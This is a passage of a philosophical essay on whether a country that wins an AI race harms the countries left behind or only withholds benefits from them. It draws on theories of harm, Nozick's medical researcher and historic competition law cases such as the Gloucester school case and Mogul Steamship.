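# Whether losing a technology race harms the losers or only withholds benefits

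## What is at stake in calling a lost technology race a harm?

A technology race is a competition between countries to be first, or furthest ahead, with a powerful invention. In the twentieth century, countries raced to build nuclear weapons and to reach the Moon. In 2026 the phrase usually refers to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose one country pulls far ahead in AI. Its firms and armed forces now have systems that do research, run businesses and plan operations much better than anything elsewhere. Exporters in other countries lose customers. Defence ministries find that they planned for a weaker opponent. Governments that used to help write international rules have less say in them. The other countries protest that the leading country has harmed them. It replies that they still have what they had before, and that it has only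 not shared what it built for itself.

Both sides describe the same events. Whether those events count as a harm or a withheld benefit matters because most people think a government must answer for damage it does abroad, but far fewer think the same about benefits it withholds.

### The race in late 2026

The American government says it is in an AI race and is winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his assurance that America leads China and everyone else. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the goal. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. China's intentions are less clear, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing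 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that there is a race at all. They point out that AI has no finish line and that knowledge of how to build it leaks out. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead in AI brings lasting economic dominance, since users switch easily between models. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, which are harder to copy than a research idea.

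Babic and Wong (2026) reach a similar conclusion through game theory in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They say the parties to a race compete for something that only one of them can enjoy and that neither can exclude the other from. AI models have the opposite properties. A firm can shut foreigners out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. Babic and Wong therefore prefer to compare AI to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate bring down a stag and a hunter who goes off alone gets a rabbit. The comparison seems to fit using AI better than being ahead in it, because two countries that run the same model still cannot both be the stronger military power.

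*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI with electricity, cars and computers. Their inventors got rich and some cities became industrial centres, but today every developed country has all three. The essay allows for two exceptions. One is nuclear weapons, because a country either had them or did not. The other would be an AI that improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes insurmountable overnight. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this second case will arise, because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity set limits. Rendall and colleagues take it more seriously because AI agents already do so much of the engineering behind new AI that the early stages of such self-improvement are arguably visible.

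If leads are short, the losers lose less and recover sooner, which makes the moral question smaller but doesn't settle it. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, which implies that other countries would miss out on something. They also observe that the only way to win a military AI race permanently would be to conquer the competitor, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. Those acts would clearly do more than withhold a benefit. It is harder to say whether the losers are harmed when a country gets ahead by its own work, stays ahead for some years, and attacks no one.

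### Who loses, and what they lose

The AI leader is the country whose firms or government hold the most capable AI systems by a clear margin. A rival is a country that tries to become the leader and fails. A bystander is a country that never tried but is affected by who leads. Bystanders can still be active in AI. Babic and Wong mention Saudi Arabia, which wants to become the third-largest AI market; France and Israel, where leading firms are pursuing specialised applications; and India, which has a supply of engineers. All four count as bystanders here as long as none of them aims for the overall lead.

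Whether losing a technology race harms the losers or only withholds benefits from them affects who can complain. A rival that hoped to beat the leader in roughly the same way is in a slightly awkward position to object, unlike a country such as Bolivia, which had no such hope.

A country that loses a technology race can suffer different kinds of loss. It may lose income, because its firms sell less or because it pays more for imports. It may lose military security, becoming less able to defend itself even though nobody has attacked it. And it may lose rank, which drops whenever another country rises past it, even if its own people are living better than before. (If the leader can also threaten to leave others worse off than they have a right to be, it has coercive power over them, which raises separate problems.) A country can suffer one of these losses without the others. A bystander country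 could earn more by using cheap foreign AI in its hospitals and offices while the same foreign systems make its army obsolete. Anyone who offers a single verdict on "losing the race" is probably thinking of only one of these losses.

It also matters whose loss it is. "China lost" could mean that officials in Beijing have less influence, or that a family in Henan earns less than it otherwise would. Either can happen without the other, and philosophers disagree about which to count. The political philosopher John Rawls modelled fair international rules as an agreement among peoples, with each people counting once. He held that a people which chooses to save and invest less than others, and then falls behind, cannot complain about the gap. Pogge (2003), in *“Assisting” the Global Poor*, objects that counting peoples equally gives less weight to each member of a populous one. He adds that a decision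 made on a society's behalf often burdens people who had no part in it, such as those born later.

Pogge's objection applies to AI with little change. A rival's government may have knowingly bet on the wrong technology, but the country's schoolchildren had no part in that choice. It therefore seems better to count losses to individual people, so that a minister's wounded pride counts as one person's loss. A state's losses would then count where they affect people's jobs, taxes, safety from attack or say in the rules they live under.

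### Harm and wrong

American politicians who fear losing the AI race agree, in effect, that losing is bad for the loser. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America fell behind in AI, it would fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and educationally. It would be strange to believe this but think that losing isn't bad for other countries. Still, a country can suffer a loss without anyone having treated it unjustly, so "harm" needs to be distinguished from "wrong".

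A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is treatment that gives them a justified complaint against whoever did it. Suppose a landlord declines to renew a lease when it ends because her daughter needs the flat, and the tenant has to move to a more expensive one an hour from his work. He is harmed, but he has no justified complaint against her because she did not owe him another lease. If she had instead changed the locks halfway through the lease, she would have wronged him even if he had found a nicer, cheaper flat that same afternoon and ended up better off.

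So evidence that a country's exports fell after another country took the lead in AI might establish a harm, but it would not establish a wrong. Even the harm depends on the baseline with which one compares the country's actual condition, and the choice of baseline is contentious. A finding of harm still matters, because someone who has set back another person's interests owes an explanation, whereas someone who has kept his own property to himself usually does not.

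### The argument from priority for compatriots

The shift matters even more between countries, because governments favour their own citizens and most people think they may. In *The bounds of nationalism*, Pogge (1996) uses the term "common nationalism" for the view that citizens and governments may care more about the flourishing of their own state and compatriots than about that of foreign ones. He argues that this priority has a limited scope.

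How far a government may favour its own citizens depends on what it is doing. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, illustrates the limits with examples about parents. A parent may buy her own child an expensive present, even if the money would do more good as toys for poorer children. Most people think she may also rescue her own child rather than two strangers' children, if she cannot save all three. But she may not kill someone else's child for the organs that would keep two of her own alive. Partiality has its widest scope in handing out benefits and very little scope when it means causing harm. McMahan expects the restrictions to be tighter still for governments and fellow nationals, since nationality is a weaker tie than family.

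Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, collected cases in which international law requires a state to treat foreigners better than its own people. A state may dam a river inside its borders to the detriment of citizens downstream, but it may not do the same to foreigners downstream on a river that crosses the border. American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear plant operators at $560 million. Goodin notes that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, the cap would not have applied to Canadian claims under international law.

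According to Goodin, the conventional explanation for this treats each country as a club for mutual benefit. The club can impose burdens on members for the common good because they share in what it produces. Outsiders have no claim on the proceeds, so the club may not impose its burdens on them. Goodin does not think this model explains membership. Foreign workers who live in a country for years contribute and often get little back, while some severely disabled citizens will always receive more than they contribute and still remain members. But the asymmetry he found in the law does not depend on the club model.

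The asymmetry is awkward for a country that leads in AI. Suppose its systems put accountants out of work at home and abroad. The government can tell the accountants at home that they share in the cheaper services and extra tax revenue, but those abroad may get neither. If the country's advance counts as harming both groups, then by the conventional standard it needs a better excuse for harming the accountants abroad.

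A defender of racing for national advantage will want to stop the reasoning before it gets that far, and has a short argument for doing so:

1. A country that loses the race only goes without benefits that the leader could have given it.
2. A government may reserve benefits for its own citizens.
3. So a government that races for national advantage wrongs no one abroad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes an objection to the claim about reserving benefits from outsiders, who ask why other people should get more just because they happen to stand in some special relationship. Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, reports a blunter objection from the philosopher Joshua Cohen. Cohen thinks that a person who could end someone's severe suffering with little sacrifice is obliged to do so, and that asking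 who caused the suffering is a distraction. Pogge replies that causing a harm is still worse than failing to prevent it when the stakes are equal. In his example, a rich person who keeps $80 rather than sponsor a child in Mali, knowing that the child will die, does not act as badly as one who kills such a child for $80.

That reply is persuasive, but it shows only which of the two acts is worse, and the first may still be wrong. McMahan also makes an exception for benefits that should be distributed by need or desert, and a cheap cure discovered by an AI system might well be one. A limited permission to put compatriots first still looks defensible, and most people who debate these questions accept it.

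The conclusion is also too strong. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing could start a war or end with humans losing control of AI. Either disaster would affect countries that never entered the race. The race creates these dangers whoever wins, and nothing in the two premises excuses a government for imposing them. At most, the argument could show that the leader does not wrong other countries by leaving them behind.

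Even that much depends on the first premise, that the losers merely go without. Pogge has disputed a similar premise about world poverty. He complained that citizens of rich countries see themselves only as potential helpers of the world's poor. He disputed the facts rather than the ranking of duties, arguing that rich countries had shaped the rules of the world economy in ways that kept others poor. His evidence included a finding, reported in *The Economist* in 1999, that rich countries' tariffs on manufactured goods from poor countries averaged four times those on goods from other rich countries. If rich countries do keep others poor in this way, he argued, the relevant duty may be the stricter one not to harm.

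Daskal accepts the strategy but objects that Pogge fails to distinguish taking part in institutions that *generate* poverty from taking part in institutions that *fail to prevent* it. Only the former breaches a duty with the force of "don't kill"; the latter is closer to a failure to rescue. Critics of an AI leader can make the same mistake. They can easily show that a country with superb AI could have made its neighbours better off and did not. To overturn the first premise, they have to show that its lead made the neighbours worse off. They then still have to answer the landlord's defence, that a setback is not always an injustice.

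The first premise is therefore the one to test, and it may hold in some cases but not others. It looks plausible when the leader invents a medicine and keeps it to itself. It looks much less plausible when the leader's firms take over an export market, or when a neighbour now has to obey the leader.

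## Worse off than what?

To decide whether losing a technology race harms the losers or only withholds benefits from them, we need a baseline to compare their condition with. Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use, and a made-up example with round numbers shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

A hypothetical bystander country has an average income of 100 per person. If nobody had raced to build powerful AI, ordinary growth of about 1% a year would have raised this to 110 in ten years. If countries had developed AI together and shared the results, it would have reached 180. Instead, another country wins the race. The winner might sell access to its AI, which the bystander's hospitals and factories use well enough to raise income to 130. The winner might keep the AI to itself, so that the bystander reaches 110, as if AI did not exist. Or the winner's firms might use the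 AI to take over the bystander's export markets, reducing the bystander's income to 95.

| What the leader does | Bystander's income | Against 100 (before the race) | Against 110 (no race) | Against 180 (joint development) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access | 130 | +30 | +20 | −50 |
| Keeps the technology to itself | 110 | +10 | 0 | −70 |
| Displaces the bystander's exports | 95 | −5 | −15 | −85 |

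The two governments could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the leader had harmed anyone. If the leader keeps its technology, the bystander has gained 10, gained nothing or lost 70, depending on the column. Displacement is a loss in all three columns, but only because the fall is fairly large. If exports had held up better and left income at 105, the bystander would have been richer than before, even though the leader's firms had cost it 5.

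The figures are averages, so a translator might still lose her job in the country that reaches 130. They also leave out military security and rank.

### Four accounts of harm

On the historical account, as Rabenberg (2015) reports it in *Harm*, an event harms someone if and only if it makes her worse off than she was before. In the example, every outcome is compared with 100, so a leader does no harm whether it sells its AI or keeps it. The account's practical attraction is that a statistics office can publish the figure of 100, while 110 and 180 are guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

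The historical account overlooks that people can lose things they were about to get. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, gives the case of someone who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness. You are no blinder than before, but that person has surely harmed you. Similarly, a leader could sabotage ten years of a neighbour's growth and, on the historical account, do no harm as long as it left the neighbour at 100. A defender might answer that the neighbour lost something it already had, its prospects. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, considers a similar answer and points out that it abandons the historical account, since the prospects matter only because of what would have come of them.

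According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held account. The word "overall" matters because someone who breaks your leg while saving your life does you some harm but leaves you better off. The account explains why it is bad to die in an accident tomorrow, even though the dead feel nothing: the victim would otherwise have had more good years.

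On the counterfactual account, the right comparison depends on which action one asks about. Northcott argues that every claim of harm contrasts what happened with some particular alternative, which often goes unstated. The same event can harm someone relative to one alternative and not relative to another, but once the speaker has fixed the alternative, there is an objective answer. The comparison is with 110 if the question is about the effect of the race, and with 130 if it is about the effect of the leader's refusal to sell when it would otherwise have sold. The 180 figure is relevant only if joint development would really have happened otherwise.

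Sometimes the bystander would have been worse off if the leader had lost. Suppose a harsher rival would then have won and pushed the bystander down to 90. If the leader displaces the bystander's exports and leaves it at 95, then on the counterfactual account the leader has benefited it by 5. Governments that race because they fear their rivals can use this argument to defend racing.

Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman discusses a man who chokes a philosopher in a rage. Without anger-management classes, the man would have dismembered him. On the counterfactual account, the choking did no harm, because the victim would otherwise have fared worse. Immerman instead asks how the victim would have fared if the attacker had done nothing at all. The philosopher would have gone about his day in peace, so the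 choking harmed him.

This remedy works well when the worse alternative is something the same person would have done, but in a race it is something somebody else would have done. If the leader had done nothing, the rival would have won and the bystander would have ended up at 90 anyway. Shiffrin holds that killing an innocent person would be harmful and wrong even if someone else were about to kill her. That seems right, so a leader cannot clear itself just by pointing to a worse rival.

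Another approach compares people's condition with what they had a right to. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle and other mid-level normative principles?*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that acts and omissions do harm when they leave a person "worse off after them than he should then be". On this view, a government that denies people what it owes them harms them, even if it leaves them no poorer than they were. The baseline in the example then depends on what the leader owes the bystander, and could be almost any number. It is 180 if the leader owes the bystander an equal part in developing AI, and probably 110 if it owes only non-interference.

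Shiffrin rejects all such comparisons. She thinks some conditions, such as pain, disability and early death, are harms in themselves, whatever came before and whatever might have happened instead. Rabenberg reports that she defines a harm as a condition so "antithetical or foreign" to a person that it clashes badly with that person's will or leaves a severe gulf between the condition and the will. Part of her reason is that most people think it matters more to avoid harming someone than to provide a benefit of the same size. That priority is hard to explain if harm and benefit are just moves down and up the same scale.

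The table doesn't show whether the bystander is in a harmful condition. If an income of 100 pays for a Norwegian standard of living, a fall to 95 means fewer holidays. If 100 barely buys enough food, people may still be in a harmful condition even after the leader sells them AI and their income rises to 130.

Rabenberg objects that people can suffer harm without ending up badly off. His examples include a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars and a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. He also imagines a magician who replaces someone's torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts when raised. The patient is not well off, but it would be strange to say that the magician harmed him. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh proposes that someone is harmed if he is either worse off or badly off. This covers the billionaire, but it still requires a baseline for judging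 whether someone is worse off.

### Batman's golf clubs

Suppose the leader plans to sell its AI abroad, but a security adviser persuades the government not to. The bystander gets 110 instead of 130. On the counterfactual account, this decision harms the bystander by 20, although the leader has taken nothing from it.

The philosopher Ben Bradley raised the same difficulty with a case that *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) discusses at length. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman's decision harms Robin. Most people, however, think Batman has only failed to benefit him.

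The account does not count every failure to give a present as a harm. Carlson and colleagues describe Clark, who idly wonders whether to give Jimmy a $50 bill and decides against it. If he hadn't decided against it, he might have kept dithering or forgotten the idea, and Jimmy still would not have got the money. So the decision may not have harmed Jimmy. This has a perverse result for AI, since a government harms the bystander if it intends to share its technology and then changes its mind, but not if it never thinks about foreigners at all.

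Defenders of counterfactual accounts have offered three replies. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (Klocksiem 2022) distinguishes between a harm occurring and someone doing harm. On this view, Robin suffers a harm when Batman keeps the clubs, but Batman does not do him harm. To do harm, an agent must be responsible for a "final" harm, one that is harmful in its own right. Stubbing a toe is harmful because it causes pain, and the pain is the final harm. An agent can be causally responsible, by starting or contributing heavily to the chain of causes, or morally responsible, by breaching an obligation. Batman was passive and owed Robin nothing, so he is not responsible in either sense.

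This would favor an AI leader. The bystander at 110 suffers a harm of 20, but the leader has not harmed it unless the leader had an obligation to share. A leader whose firms push the bystander down to 95 plays an active part, so it does harm even if it has breached no obligation.

Carlson and colleagues doubt that Batman's decision can be a harm to Robin without Batman having done Robin harm. A person who performs a kick kicks, they point out, and it would be surprising if "harm" worked differently. They also ask what final harm the decision leads to. It causes Robin no pain, so the only plausible candidate is a "negative event", such as Robin's *not* being as happy as he would have been. But if negative events count, everybody is always suffering harm. Even if Jimmy receives $50, he suffers the harm of not receiving $1,000. A bystander that buys AI and reaches 130 suffers the harm of not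 reaching 180, and of not reaching 500. This objection seems more serious than the one about grammar, since such an account cannot help anyone decide who has a complaint.

Purves (2019), in *Harming as making worse off*, changes the account itself. He counts an event as a harm only if it *makes* a person have her level of well-being, rather than just *allowing* her to have it. Someone who knocks over a vase makes it fall, while someone who sees it wobble and doesn't catch it allows it to fall. A leader that keeps its AI to itself allows the bystander's income to stay at 110, so it does no harm. A leader that takes over the bystander's export markets makes the bystander's income 95, so it does harm. Most people would judge both cases the same way.

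Unfortunately Purves's account goes wrong when the leader is moderately generous. Carlson and colleagues use an example in which Batman owns two sets of clubs, one superb and the other slightly worse. He gives Robin the slightly worse set. If he hadn't, he would have given him the superb one. Batman's gift makes Robin as well off as he is, and Robin would have been even better off without it, so on Purves's account the gift harms Robin. If Batman had kept both sets, he would only have allowed Robin to go without, and so would have done no harm. (Carlson and colleagues direct the example at Klocksiem, whose view has the same defect.)

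The AI version is quite realistic. A leader sells foreigners last year's model, which takes the bystander to 130. Otherwise it would have sold them the newest model, which would have taken the bystander to 150. On Purves's account, the sale harms the bystander, but refusing to sell anything, which would have left it at 110, does not. A foreign ministry that believed this would have a reason to sell nothing. Immerman's account handles the case better. In his example, a man cheers up a sad friend with kind words when he would otherwise have taken her out for a meal. Immerman says the kind words did not harm her because they left her better off than if the man had done nothing. By the same reasoning, selling the older model benefits the bystander by 20, because it raises the bystander from 110 to 130.

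Purves's line between making and allowing may depend partly on a prior judgement about ownership, and the ownership of an AI system trained on the world's writing is open to dispute. He wants to distinguish the Joker, who takes the clubs from Robin's porch after delivery, from a Batman who carries them from his own doorstep back to his garage. Both pick up some clubs and walk off with them, so the difference seems to lie in whose clubs they are and whose porch they were on. Purves draws on work by Fiona Woollard in which it matters who a resource belongs to.

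Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, sees no need for a repair. He accepts that Batman harms Robin preventively, as someone harms a blind person by stopping the surgeon. He thinks the contrary intuition can be explained away, and that his position fits various plausible views about how much harm matters morally. On this view, the leader that cancels its plan to sell harms the bystander by 20.

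Showing that the leader harms the bystander may not give the bystander much of a complaint. If Batman harms Robin, then some harms hardly call for an apology, and the leader can reply that its own harm is one of those. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) treats the existence of such harms as a cost of the whole approach and argues that Feit's defence does not overcome it. Feit may be right about the word "harm". But a defender of the racing government could then argue that it wrongs no one abroad because it "merely prevents a gain", rather than because it "does not harm" them, and the bystander would still have to explain why a prevented gain is grounds for complaint.

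### Nozick's medical researcher

A better example for the leader than Batman is someone who takes the only water hole in a desert. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) that this person may not charge whatever he likes for the water. Nozick adopts a condition, which he derives from John Locke, that taking an unowned thing does not create a full property right if it worsens the position of others who can no longer use it.

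Nozick then describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients are no worse off than if he had never existed, because they can still get the same chemicals, which his purchases did not make scarce. Nozick thinks this holds even if they will die without the drug. He compares the researcher to a surgeon who is the only person able to perform some operation. She eats to have the strength to work, but food is easy to get, so she doesn't deprive anyone else of it.

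Many readers will think that a researcher who lets patients die over the price behaves very badly. If so, his wrong is failing to rescue them rather than making them ill. Nozick's example is persuasive on the narrower question of harm. It matches the middle row of the table, where the leader keeps its technology and the bystander is exactly as well off as it would have been without a race.

By Nozick's test, training AI models on text from all over the world does not give the rest of the world a stake in the result, because copying a Bolivian novel doesn't take it away from anyone. In that respect, text is even more plentiful than the chemicals in his example. The novelist may still object that a company used her work without asking or paying, but the natural remedy is to pay her. Similarly, a baker who steals eggs owes the farmer for them, but the farmer does not become part-owner of the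 bakery. A claim to a share of the product seems more reasonable, however, when the product is made almost entirely from what was taken.

Physical inputs fit the example less well. AI also needs advanced chips, electricity, minerals and engineers, and a leader may get many of these from abroad. If its firms buy most of the world's best chips, foreign hospitals and universities will pay more for the rest or do without. The researcher's purchase of chemicals was harmless because it left plenty for everyone else. Suppose competition for chips leaves the bystander at 108 when it would otherwise have reached 110. The leader, like the researcher, has kept its technology to itself, but it has also made the bystander worse off by 2.

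Nozick would probably not be troubled by that. His baseline is very low, roughly how people would fare without any system of private property, and he expects violations only in catastrophes or on desert islands. A hospital that cannot afford new chips is far above that level. But few governments would accept such a low baseline for themselves, and Nozick's example of the researcher does not depend on it. The patients are no worse off than they would be in an ordinary world where the researcher had done other work.

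Whether others are worse off can also depend on how much time has passed. Nozick considers someone who finds a medicinal substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, since nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, and Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might shrink accordingly. He treats patents similarly. People who invent the same thing independently should be free to use and sell it, and a patent should last about as long as others would have taken to invent the same thing.

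That could be a short time for AI, judging by how soon DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, though OpenAI's release had given DeepSeek a hint. Nozick's reasoning therefore supports letting a leader keep its own systems secret, but not letting it stop other countries from building theirs.

The biggest difference between the drug and AI is that the drug does nothing to people who don't take it. A leader that refuses to sell AI to foreigners will presumably still use it at home, and that use can harm them. Suppose the researcher gives his drug only to the workers in his own factory. They never miss a day, and the factory across the road loses its customers. Its workers are no sicker than before, but they lose their jobs. In the same way, a leader can move from the middle row of the table to the bottom row without deciding to, by using at home the AI it refuses to sell. The researcher's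 defence then covers only the refusal to sell, and the leader would need another defence for the exports that other countries lose.

### Choosing a baseline

One could decline to choose among the three columns. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) argues against Alastair Norcross, who thinks an act only makes the world worse than some alternatives would and better than others would, with no further fact about whether it harms. On Norcross's view, the three columns would be all there is to know. But a bystander that complains to the leader has to say which column its complaint rests on and why the leader should care about that column.

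It also has to do so without assuming what it is meant to prove. One of Bradley's requirements for a theory of harm, which Rabenberg discusses, is that it should not presuppose that harming is wrong. The entitlement baseline has trouble meeting this requirement. A bystander that believes it had a right to share in AI will conclude that the leader harmed it, and the leader, which believes no such thing, will disagree. Each has to decide what the leader owed before it can judge whether there was harm, so neither learns anything from the question. The baseline also implies, oddly, that the landlord who declines to renew her tenant's lease does not harm him, however much he loses by moving, because she did not owe him another lease. Shiffrin makes a related objection to tying harm to what people deserve. Deserved harm would then be impossible, yet even deserved punishment seems to need special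 justification because it does harm.

Comparing the bystander's income with 180 has the same fault, though less obviously. Northcott discusses a person who lives happily in one country but would have lived even more happily in another. Living in the first country does harm him relative to living in the second. But everybody is harmed relative to some alternative, since we can at least conceive of a world without ageing. The bystander therefore needs a reason to choose joint development over other alternatives as the comparison. It has one if governments had already agreed to develop AI jointly and the leader then backed out. It might also have one if the leader owed it joint development, but whether the leader did is again the question in dispute.

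The historical baseline doesn't depend on any claim about rights, but it cannot explain why it is wrong to stop the surgeon. Shiffrin's account doesn't depend on the leader owing anyone anything either. It is useful for deciding which countries most need help, but less useful for deciding what the leader has done to them, since AI may have had no part in causing a poor country's terrible condition.

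That leaves 110, the income the bystander would have had without a race. This seems the best baseline, partly because the leader has already more or less accepted it. A government that says it has only declined to share what it built implies that other countries are as well off as if it had never built anything, an empirical claim that can be false. Against this baseline, a leader that sells access benefits the bystander by 20, one that keeps its technology to itself and has no other effect abroad neither harms nor benefits it, and one that displaces the bystander's exports harms it by 15.

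Using "no race" as the baseline is open to some objection. It assumes that nobody raced, but the leader controlled only its own decision, and if it had stayed out, its rival might have won and done more damage. Leaving both of them out of the comparison stops each from using the other as an excuse, in line with Shiffrin's point about the second killer. A government that entered the race reluctantly, to keep a worse one from winning, may feel that this is unfair. It has a case, but the case seems to be that the harm was justified, and a country that has lost 15 can reasonably ask to hear that justification.

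The comparison is also difficult in practice because nobody can observe what would have happened. The leader's economists will say the bystander was heading for 105, and the bystander's economists will say 115. Courts face the same problem when they estimate what an injured worker would have earned, but they still settle on a figure.

Nozick would not compensate the bystander for the 15. His condition on property explicitly excludes the case in which I take materials, make some of what you are selling and compete with you. He puts "worsen" in quotation marks when he describes what this does to you, as if it were not quite real worsening. But you are worse off by the no-race baseline. If you still have no complaint, the reason must be something about competition, since you have lost something.

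## Why does losing a fair competition usually give no ground for complaint?

John Stuart Mill, in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), accepts that people who lose a competition suffer a real loss. He writes that whoever succeeds in a competitive examination or an overcrowded profession benefits from the losers' wasted effort and disappointment. Yet he holds that the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this loss, because people in general do better when each can pursue what he wants without being deterred by the disappointment it may cause others. He thinks society should interfere only when someone wins by methods that the general interest forbids, namely "fraud or treachery, and force."

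Mill accepts that the loser suffers a loss. He holds that only damage to other people's interests can justify society in interfering with someone, and he uses the failed candidate to show that such damage does not always justify it. He adds that these conflicts often arise from bad social institutions, though some would arise under any institutions. A country that loses a technology race might use that remark to object to a world in which countries settle who leads by racing, even if it admits that the winner did nothing unusual.

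Adam Smith made much the same distinction. In a passage reprinted in AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith Comics*, he says that a man in the race for wealth and honours may "run as hard as he can", but that the spectators will turn on him if he jostles a competitor or throws one down. This rule doesn't depend on how much the others lose by his running.

### A school and a shipping line

Long before Smith and Mill, English judges called such losses *damnum absque injuria*, loss without legal injury. Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval law reports, describes a case of 1410 in which two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a man who had opened a rival school. A local prior had appointed the two, claiming an ancient right to choose the town's schoolmasters. They used to charge 40 pence or two shillings (24 pence) a quarter for each child, but after the rival arrived they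 could get only 12 pence.

Justice Hankford compared the masters to the owner of a mill. If a neighbour builds a second mill and the first one's profits fall, the owner has no claim. It is different if the neighbour disturbs the water running to the first mill. Justice Hill said that the masters had no property in their posts, and that it was a virtuous and charitable thing, and an "ease" to the people, when another qualified man came to teach children. The masters' lawyer replied that the owner of a market could sue someone who set up a competing market to his damage. The masters lost anyway and had to pay a fine. (The case is a slightly untidy precedent, because Chief Justice Thirning also thought that teaching was a spiritual matter which his court couldn't try.)

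The competition was rougher in the case of the Mogul Steamship Company. In 1884 a group of shipowners in the China trade formed an association to regulate their rates. According to The Spectator, Mogul was a member at first, but the others shut it out in 1885. The association then offered a 5% rebate to shippers who dealt only with its members. When Mogul sent ships to collect cargo, the association sent more ships and underbid it. The association also threatened to drop agents who worked for Mogul.

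Mogul sued and lost. In the Court of Appeal's 1889 judgment, *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co*, Lord Justice Bowen called the episode a "war of competition". He found that the owners intended no harm beyond what was bound to follow from wanting all the tea freights for themselves. The House of Lords agreed in 1891, in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, that Mogul had no right to sue, though most of the judges thought the owners couldn't have enforced their agreement against each other. Lord Esher had dissented in the Court of Appeal because he thought the owners had cut their rates much further than any trade purpose required, in order to interfere with Mogul's business.

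Modern British competition law would forbid such a cartel, so Lord Esher has more or less won the argument. "Fair competition" evidently has no fixed meaning that could simply be carried over to states. The Privy Council, a British court that heard appeals from Australia, described the rule more cautiously in *Attorney-General of the Commonwealth v. Adelaide Steamship Co. Ltd* (1913). Nobody may interfere with another person's trade without "just cause or excuse", but pursuing one's own trade in good faith can sometimes be such an excuse. On this reading, the winner owes the loser a justification and usually has a good one, though people disagree about what it is.

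### The loser had no right to the prize

Many philosophers now give an answer similar to Hill's remark that the masters had no property in their posts. The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell argues against this answer in *Competition Wrongs* (2020), and treats Arthur Ripstein and Ronald Dworkin as its defenders.

Ripstein argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that the law should protect people's sovereignty instead of trying to prevent harm. A person's sovereignty is the sphere in which she answers only to herself. A mousetrap maker loses sales when a competitor invents a better trap, and a restaurant loses diners when the hotel next door shuts. No one has taken charge of anything that was the loser's to control in either case, and the size of the loss doesn't change that.

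Dworkin, in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), calls what the loser suffers "bare competition harm". He pictures people as swimmers in separate lanes. One of them may get the blue ribbon, the job, or the house on the hill that another wanted, without entering the other's lane. Deliberate harm involves crossing into another person's lane, for instance by usurping her decision about what happens to her own body. Dworkin argues that bare competition harm is permissible because nobody could even begin to lead a life if it were forbidden.

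This account fits the miller well, since he has a claim to the flow of water but none to the customers. It also explains why a schoolmaster who loses 70% of his fee has no better case than one who loses 5%. It explains less well where the rights come from. If the masters' lawyer was correct about markets, a medieval market owner could sue over the same kind of loss that a schoolmaster had to bear, because the authorities had given the market owner a protected position. Anyone who says that a loser had no right to the prize may therefore only be reporting what somebody in power once decided.

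Dworkin's argument also applies better to people than to governments. A person who could never apply for a job that someone else wanted would have no career. But a country can run good schools and hospitals, and defend its borders, without trying to become the world's most powerful country. The argument might still apply to the scientists and companies in the leading country, who do have lives and careers, but it gives less support to a state programme whose purpose is dominance.

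Dworkin also doesn't seem to think that people must share their good fortune with the whole world. *Dignified Morality*, a commentary on his work, notes that he does not require people rich in oil to share its value with strangers on the other side of the globe. The same reasoning could reasonably apply to an AI leader's gains.

The winner of a technology race between states can use fair competition as a defence only if the losers had no right to what they lost and the winner did not interfere with them. Lost exports seem to give no ground for complaint, since no country has a right to foreign customers. A leader that sabotaged a rival's data centres would have interfered, so the defence would fail. Military security is harder to classify because a country, unlike a swimmer in a race, may be less safe when its rival gets stronger.

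### The loser agreed to compete

Lord Bramwell, one of the judges in the House of Lords, thought it somewhat unreasonable for Mogul to complain of practices it had once taken part in and wanted to take part in again. Many people react similarly to bad losers. If you sit an examination for ten places with a hundred other candidates, you know you will probably fail and sit it anyway.

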